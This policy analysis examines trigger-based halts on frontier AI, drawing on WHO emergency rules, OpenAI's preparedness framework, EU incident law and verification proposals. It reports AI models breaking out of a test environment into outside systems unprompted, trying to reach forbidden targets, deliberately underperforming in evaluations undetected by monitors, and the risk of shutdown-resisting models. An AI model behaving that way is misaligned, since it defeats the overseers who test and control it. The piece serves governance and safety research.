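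The best explanation for why the WHO has kept the emergency instead of moving to standing recommendations is that the emergency label is useful, since the label is the main thing it would give up. The committee's advice to Senegal shows that members value emergency declarations as a way to prompt governments to act. A Director-General would also be blamed for ending the emergency shortly before a resurgence, while renewing it once more carries almost no risk for him. This explanation is inferred from incentives, because the committee's published reasons concern only danger and timing.

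### Automatic expiry or automatic continuation

The designers of a trigger-activated regime have to decide what happens if nobody acts.

| | Automatic expiry | Automatic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no decision | The measures end | The measures stay |
| Who has to make the case | Those who want to keep them | Those who want to end them |
| Who benefits from deadlock | Those who want to end them | Those who want to keep them |

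Deadlock matters most where several governments must agree. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's mandate. If the mandate had lasted until the Security Council voted to end it, Russia's veto could not have closed the panel.

Automatic expiry also creates many chances to stop too soon. Suppose a danger persists for twelve years, and reviewers have a 5% chance of wrongly letting the measures lapse at each review. The measures would have a 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%, chance of surviving 48 quarterly renewals, and a 0.95¹², or about 54%, chance of surviving 12 yearly ones. Real reviewers would not make independent errors like this, and the WHO can declare an emergency again if it stops too early. Even so, short expiry periods best suit dangers that are likely to pass quickly.

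Polio shows the opposite failure, an emergency that does not end. Under the rules, the WHO's advice expires after three months unless someone justifies keeping it. In practice the committee starts from its previous statement, and much of the advice in 2026 repeats that of 2021 word for word. Anyone who thinks the emergency should end must now make the case for ending it, although no rule requires this. This was possible because the people who decide lose little by renewing the advice, and because a single official makes the final decision, so no one else can block renewal.

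An expiry date therefore needs an exit test that the regime sets at the start, before anyone has a stake in the emergency continuing. The test could be a number, such as twelve months without international spread of the wild virus. The regime could also cap the number of renewals and then require a move to long-term rules, with a new declaration if the danger grows again. Article 15 seems to have been intended to work in a similar way, but it left the number of renewals to the Director-General. The same choice would arise over a halt to AI training, where renewal would be expensive for the companies that had to stay idle.

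## Triggers already in use for AI

Companies and governments already use triggers for AI, though none of these triggers has the reach of an international treaty. Some leading developers have promised to add safeguards or stop work once a model shows a dangerous capability, and laws in the EU and California require developers to report certain incidents. Both kinds of trigger were first seriously tested in 2026. OpenAI declared that a model had reached its highest danger level for hacking and released it two days later. The European Commission was still studying the companies' answers in December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test.

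### How a company's trigger works

An if-then commitment consists of a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, and a response promised in advance. OpenAI published its first framework of such commitments in December 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of OpenAI's framework, tracks three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research, including the model's own improvement. Each could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

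Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company's computers. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

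OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It treats the results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Since no score is decisive, a group of senior staff weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. The declaring authority is therefore the company that built the model, whereas a government with an outbreak cannot decide whether the WHO declares an emergency.

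The promise to halt has other weak points. OpenAI writes the standard for ending the halt and judges whether it has met that standard. It may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's.

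The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also narrowed the trigger most relevant to loss of control. The earlier version tracked "model autonomy" as a whole. Of that category, the new one tracks only self-improvement. It moves the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown to a list for further research, because OpenAI considered its account of that danger too immature. If a model shows this ability, the suggested response is to start tracking the ability. The model in the opening example of a treaty audit would therefore not trigger a halt under this framework by copying itself to a second machine and editing the log.

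### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

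On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

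| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its models have breached Hugging Face | Pauses some advanced training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | Pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security rules |
| 18 August | No change | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold and announces that it will revise the framework |
| 28 August | No change | Restarts a large training run |
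| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judges the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | No change | Releases GPT-6 Astra |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The company never stopped all development of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it would slow the work until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it was still describing the update as forthcoming.

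OpenAI can reply that it made no formal finding until 1 September, by which time it had set the stricter standards and met them. This is a fair reading of the text, but it means a company can avoid the halt clause by delaying its finding until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it declared Astra Critical. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the same gap for doubtful cases.

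OpenAI's slowdown was still real. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to the company's research, and estimates that monitoring its models takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. No law required OpenAI to accept these burdens. But it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause in the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, so the clearest halt followed an embarrassing incident rather than a test result.

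One of the new internal rules is stricter than the framework. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Doubt about a single task is therefore grounds for stopping it, whereas doubt about Astra as a whole led to a partial pause.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by arguing that it behaved better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of attempts, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%, which leaves about one in twelve for other layers of protection to catch.

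Anthropic, by contrast, argued that month that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that how long and how strong such efforts would be depended on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developers intend.

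### Outside tests of the rating

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security than the one the institute used in the spring, and its designers had not planted a way in.

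These results fit a Critical rating, but the tests had limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was right for a capability test, which should measure what the model can do if they fail. The lack of a security team and the setup error are better reasons to be cautious about the results.

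Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), another outside evaluation, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and find a way to take full control of a hardened operating system. These findings can all be true if the testers mean different things by "hardened". This threshold depends on that word as much as a WHO emergency depends on "extraordinary", but the framework does not define "hardened" precisely.

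The institute's report came almost three months after Astra's release. It could support or undermine the company's rating, but it could not delay the release.

A more basic problem is that a model might hide its abilities from the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that, when testers pushed it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had no comparable evidence of Astra doing this on its own, and found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But if-then commitments depend on tests that detect the capability, and Astra was getting harder to check by reading its written reasoning. The framework suggests finding a test that overcomes the deception or assuming the worst plausible score.

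### Laws that start with an incident

The legal triggers are mostly events that have already happened, rather than model capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires reports of four kinds of "serious incidents": death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses the term "critical safety incidents". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company released in May 2026 to show how it meets both sets of rules, includes its procedures for detecting and reporting these incidents.

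Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that both laws usually wait for harm. In California, the theft of a powerful model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may discover the theft within hours, but it cannot see what the thief does with the model, so it may never learn that its duty to report has begun.

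One exception in California's law covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. The International Health Regulations offer a broader precedent, because a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for similar treatment of AI incidents when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

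A developer cannot quickly tell whether an incident has breached an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, because someone must first list the obligations and decide what would count as breaking each. California's thresholds for the most serious harm are much clearer: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

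### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed their own procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation, whatever the harm so far.
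4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done irreversible harm in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can lead to escalation, an alert to share information or offer help, or no international response. Harm at level 4 or 5 that spreads across borders triggers escalation. The team applied the criteria to ten cases and varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

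| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| An AI agent platform exposes its database | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
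| An army reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made propaganda | Escalate |
| A propaganda network plants false stories in AI training data | Escalate |

Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The clearest results came from events with a definite start and an obvious role for AI. Grouping related incidents made a large difference for Grok, which produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but the images rate higher as a group. EU rules already require financial firms to group computer failures that share a cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the AI laws.

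Psychological harm fits badly into any system built around incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that number counted as a trigger, the emergency would never end, the same difficulty the WHO has with polio. If it did not, the law would not cover a large and continuing harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering a response when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. That would require a reliable baseline, and AI companies own most of the data.

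The study is too small to show how often real rules would miss an incident. The researchers chose the cases to cover different dangers, and other assessors might have judged them differently. They also designed the criteria they were testing and had no independent list of right answers. Two of the five escalations seem questionable under the study's own criteria, because neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The researchers say the scale captures such harms poorly, and they justify escalating both cases by the harms' combined severity. That is reasonable, but it means they decided both cases by judgement rather than by the written threshold.

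The finding about confirmed harm is stronger because it rests on the wording of the laws, not the ten cases. It also applies to the summer's incidents, which came after the study's April 2026 cut-off. OpenAI's models escaped their developer's control, so the third criterion would probably have triggered immediate escalation of the Hugging Face breach. Under the EU definition, someone would first have to establish what harm the breach did.

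### What the EU did about the escaped agents

After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Staff had accidentally left the models connected to the internet, so the models did not break out of isolation.

OpenAI and Anthropic published some information voluntarily. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, considered it insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews revealed the requests on 14 October, just over two months after the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

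By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

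The duties may not apply, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned the law's reach as soon as the inquiry became public. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If the exemption applies, the law will cover a model after release but not during testing, when these agents escaped and when a conditional treaty would be most needed.

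The disclosures led a regulator to ask questions, but by early December they had led to no formal finding or order to stop anything, and OpenAI had made its pauses voluntarily.

### No one to declare an AI emergency

No public official or body has a specific mandate to declare an international AI emergency with legal consequences. The EU's AI Office enforces one regional law, and the UK's AI Security Institute can test a model and publish what it finds. The UN Security Council has a general power over threats to the peace, but any permanent member could veto its use for AI.

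There is therefore no designated body to receive reports of the incidents that Gomez and colleagues would escalate. A developer can tell its own government, or several governments, and each can decide whether to treat the report as urgent. In a companion article, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point out that developers could not have reported some of the propaganda campaigns, which left no trace in the developers' systems. Only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. A declaring authority for AI would also need reports from outside the industry, much as the WHO found the first Wuhan cases through a website and a machine-translated news story.

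## How far the precedents carry over to an AI halt

A halt to AI training would start with a prediction about a model inside a company's data centre, whereas a health emergency starts with patients and a nuclear emergency with a damaged plant. A halt would also burden the countries concerned far more than a health alert usually does. These differences make the precedents weaker, but not useless. AI's measured capabilities double in months, whereas COVID-19 infections doubled in days, so a short delay would matter less for AI, provided that nothing irreversible happened in the meantime.

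### Detecting a secret training run

Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl accident from across the Baltic, but a training run releases nothing that a foreign air filter could catch. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 to 100,000, and notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore verify limits on training by tracking the chips. Barnett, who works at the same institute, adds that governments would have to move every large cluster into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Satellite images, power supplies and sales records could help show whether any chips had gone elsewhere.

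Outsiders cannot see inside the plant, which is the weakness that the ruthenium cloud exposed. A satellite can show that a data centre draws a gigawatt of power, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Monitoring devices that can tell the difference are still prototypes and demonstrations. Rivals that did not trust the devices could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the power was off, but this would also stop all the harmless work.

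Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to open military data centres. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many clusters, each of which might be too small to monitor. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) both draw on this precedent. But missiles are easier to count than computations are to identify, so the nuclear precedent is better evidence of what rivals will tolerate than of what inspectors would find.

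### Acting on a forecast

The WHO also relies partly on forecasts when it declares a PHEIC, since the event need only pose a risk to other states. But epidemiologists can compare a new virus with earlier epidemics, whereas nobody has records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one.

In response, Wagman proposes agreeing on early-warning indicators, including rapid growth in the research that AI systems carry out on their own. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already tried to measure something close to this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence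 had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to interpret it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty slowed development once progress reached twice its earlier pace, the United States could cite the bottom of that range to argue that the threshold had not been met, and China could cite the top to argue that it had, without either misusing the evidence. Even with an agreed indicator, somebody must decide what the measurement shows. If the evidence is secret, the Chinese institute would also have to trust its American counterpart's reading of it, or vice versa.

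### What a halt would cost

In the earlier model of a health declaration, acting is worthwhile when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. For example, if a six-month halt to AI training would cost $200 billion and would avoid $20 trillion in losses from a real danger, the threshold is only 1%. If experts put the probability at 2%, the halt is worthwhile, even though 98 of 100 such halts would turn out to be unnecessary. When the WHO raises frequent false alarms, the main losses are its credibility and some tourist revenue. An AI body using the same reasoning would impose a $200 billion loss with each false alarm, and few governments would tolerate many of those.

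Rivalry adds to the cost. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States stopped alone for that long, it would lose its lead, while a halt that bound both countries would roughly preserve it. In Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the two legal scholars argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Whether that is right depends on what a secret lead would be worth. Imagine that each country values the outcomes as follows:

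| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain ourselves | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

Racing against a restrained rival is worth only 2 here because the winner might lose control of its own system. If the rival restrains itself with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is better when *q* is above one half, which fits Wagman's view that restraint makes sense only when each side is confident enough about the other.

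Now suppose that a secret lead is worth 4. Racing is then always better, even for a country confident that its rival will comply, but penalties could change that. If a country that cheats loses 3 points when caught, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 4 minus 3 times the chance of being caught. That is less than the 3 points from complying once the chance is above one in three. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make the risks and consequences of cheating serious enough to deter governments.

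No health or fisheries agreement has had to offset an incentive this large. The nearest precedents come from arms control, where states gave up possible military advantages. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 slowed the building of warships for about fourteen years, although several parties violated its intent or its terms before Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972, and the United States withdrew from the agreement thirty years later. These limits applied from the start, however, so they show that rivals can accept strategic restraint for a long time, but not that they would accept it at short notice because a committee called for it.

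### How much an AI delay would matter

METR tracks progress by time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take such a person, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

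The formula for the COVID-19 delay, 2^(delay ÷ doubling time), applies here too.

| Delay | A comparable delay in the precedents | Growth factor | A 27-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | COVID-19 declaration | 1.05 | 28 hours |
| 32 days | Level 7 rating for Fukushima | 1.22 | 33 hours |
| 1 year | Kivu Ebola declaration (over 11 months) | 10 | About 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |

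At the slower growth rates measured in early 2020, COVID-19 infections more than doubled in eight days. Testing institutes would have to delay for four and a half months before AI time horizons grew as much, so experts who want another week of evidence have a better case with AI than they had with the coronavirus. Slow procedures are a bigger worry than a week's wait for evidence. By early December 2026, the European Commission had gone more than four months without a formal finding on OpenAI's escaped agents, which is long enough for time horizons to double.

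The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and it never changed by more than 10%. Within that margin, a year's delay would multiply time horizons by about 8 to 13. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

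A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than it affects the table.

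Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If he is right, useful capability would grow far less than tenfold during a year's delay. This is only limited reassurance about hacking, which resembles a benchmark in that an attempted break-in either works or doesn't.

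Progress might also speed up. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the faster pace at Anthropic to AI doing AI research. If this shortened the doubling time for time horizons to 1.8 months, they would grow by a factor of 1.5 during a 32-day delay and by a factor of about 100 during a one-year delay.

### Jumps and permanent damage

The formula also equates capability with harm. Every additional infection makes somebody ill, but a model with a longer time horizon may do no damage until it can do one particular dangerous thing. Capability also rises in steps, when a developer finishes a training run. An eight-day delay between two runs might do no harm, while the same delay at the end of a run might allow a dangerous model to be completed.

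Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a trained model has been deleted, a problem Barnett describes as unsolved. A developer could erase every copy and still fail to convince a rival government. Training creates many copies across many chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can copy in under 15 minutes.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals a dangerous model's weights. The chance of a theft during the delay is then about 0.5% for 8 days, 2% for 32 days and 22% for a year. These figures are invented, but they show why growth in time horizons can understate the risk of waiting. Capabilities would grow by only 5% in eight days, but a theft in that time could make a later halt pointless.

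### Losing the ability to stop

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide that they want to. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways this might happen and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The almost irreversible ones are:

- continued improvement in algorithms
- new methods that need much less computing power for training
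- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can survive and spread without human help

Better algorithms could cause this without any incident. The MIRI draft assumes that they cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, but some estimates go as high as 60. At a factor of 60, a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to less than 2 × 10²² after a year to stop the same models. Eventually a developer could train them on clusters too small for anyone to find.

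The problem gets worse after training, because a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Governments would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Health emergencies don't pose quite the same problem, because although people die when a declaration comes late, health ministries can still isolate patients and trace contacts the next day.

Barnett also sees no reliable way to tell when a point of no return is near, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring devices and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. Each of these measures would make a later halt possible without halting development now.

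The grades for reversibility are one researcher's judgement, and his institute already favours stopping. Chip tracking would also do more commercial and diplomatic harm than "relatively small costs" suggests. But the argument does show a real gap in a treaty that stays idle until experts find a danger. The health regulations require governments to maintain disease surveillance at all times, and only the emergency powers depend on a declaration. A conditional AI treaty with no monitoring before its trigger would have little in place to use once it was triggered.

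### What the 2026 proposals borrow

Wagman's pact would slow development at early warning signs. As with the bluefin tuna rule, governments would agree on their response in advance. The pact's indicators would be harder to agree on than fish counts, and ICCAT's members departed from their formula the first time it required a cut.

Chatham House assumes the opposite, that binding AI rules will probably have to wait for a crisis. It wants governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and methods of implementation, but keep the parts modular so that governments could adapt them to the crisis that occurred. Its model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a deal to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which existed as a full draft years before governments were ready to adopt it.

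At the national level, emergency powers would switch on automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. AI safety institutes would become the technical authorities. Banking has had an automatic trigger since the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. This is a useful precedent because the firms are powerful and the duties are costly, though the trigger doesn't stop the banks from operating.

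Chatham House found that past crises produced lasting rules when all the major powers suffered, the cause was clear and suitable institutions already existed. COVID-19 met few of these conditions, and governments spent much of their effort on blame. The same might happen after an AI accident. The Hugging Face breach had a clear cause, but the victim was a single company, and China had no comparable loss. A plan that waits for a crisis also fails if the crisis is one of Barnett's irreversible events.

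*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) focuses on audits and argues that states can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify. If so, an AI regime could improve on the health regulations, under which no outsider checks a government's answers about an outbreak. As the redactions at Anthropic show, auditors would need permission to reveal the decisive evidence, because without it they could not easily persuade a rival state.

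Diplomacy is less advanced than these plans. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. That aim is much easier to agree on than a halt, because it restrains third parties rather than the two countries themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition makes even these talks vulnerable to disputes over access and verification.

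In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for something more ambitious, asking the US government to develop the means to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

### When to lift the limits

A halt also needs conditions for ending it, and the treaties that Finke reviewed are little help here. They include agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none of them says when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can withdraw.

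Finke judges possible exit conditions for a cap on training compute by four criteria. In order of importance, a condition should capture whether the risk has really fallen, leave states enough control over their own policy, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
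| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body specifies the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

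The grades are rough judgements, and some are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but warns that it would provide little evidence about the safety of more powerful systems. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, and it is hard to define. A treaty might require a capable model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful content. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a model, and none of them defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated all ten within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

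Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built leading data centre took to construct. This would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

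The plan avoids an indefinite emergency like the one for polio, but its cap would expire if governments agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, so any country that wanted to resume development would gain from deadlock. A pause on a single model is easier to end, because testers can re-examine the model after the company has changed it. A wider halt of the kind Barten described in TIME would face all of Finke's difficulties.

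### Four ways to trigger a halt

The precedents suggest four designs, which fail in different ways.

| Design | Speed | False alarms | Legitimacy | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert finding | From two days to over 11 months at the WHO | Depends on how experts weigh a needless halt against a missed danger | Strong on evidence, weaker on consent | Whoever employs the experts or controls their data |
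| Political vote | From the same day to never in the Security Council | Few | Strong among the states that vote | Any state with a veto |
| Pre-agreed rule | Immediate once the data meet the conditions, which took months for the pandemic bonds | Fixed by the numbers chosen | Strong on adoption, weaker when the rule hurts | Whoever chooses the numbers or supplies the data |
| Halt that stands unless voted down | 30 days for the sanctions on Iran | Potentially many | Weak with the state that must stop | Whoever can start the process |

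An expert finding works well as a trigger when the evidence needs interpretation, as most evidence about AI does. Its weakness is that the best-placed testers, unlike the WHO's experts, may work for the government with the most to lose or need the developer's permission to look inside the model.

A political vote would produce few needless halts, but if the United States and China had vetoes, they could also block necessary ones.

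In principle, a pre-agreed rule removes the last-minute veto. But if the rule relied on a proxy such as training compute, developers would have a strong incentive to stay just below the published threshold.

If a vote were needed to block a halt rather than to start one, as in the snapback procedure for Iran, the halt could begin while governments argued. But this would also invite misuse, since either power could complain in order to slow the other. Restoring sanctions on Iran imposed no equivalent limits on the governments that complained. If an AI complaint paused training in both countries, a false alarm would slow the accuser too, which would discourage frivolous complaints and perhaps some justified ones.

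*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a role for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly would be harder for either to capture and could give a halt a legitimacy that appointed experts lack. But its members would need time to meet and learn about the subject, so it seems better suited to deciding in advance how much risk to accept than to judging a half-trained model within days.
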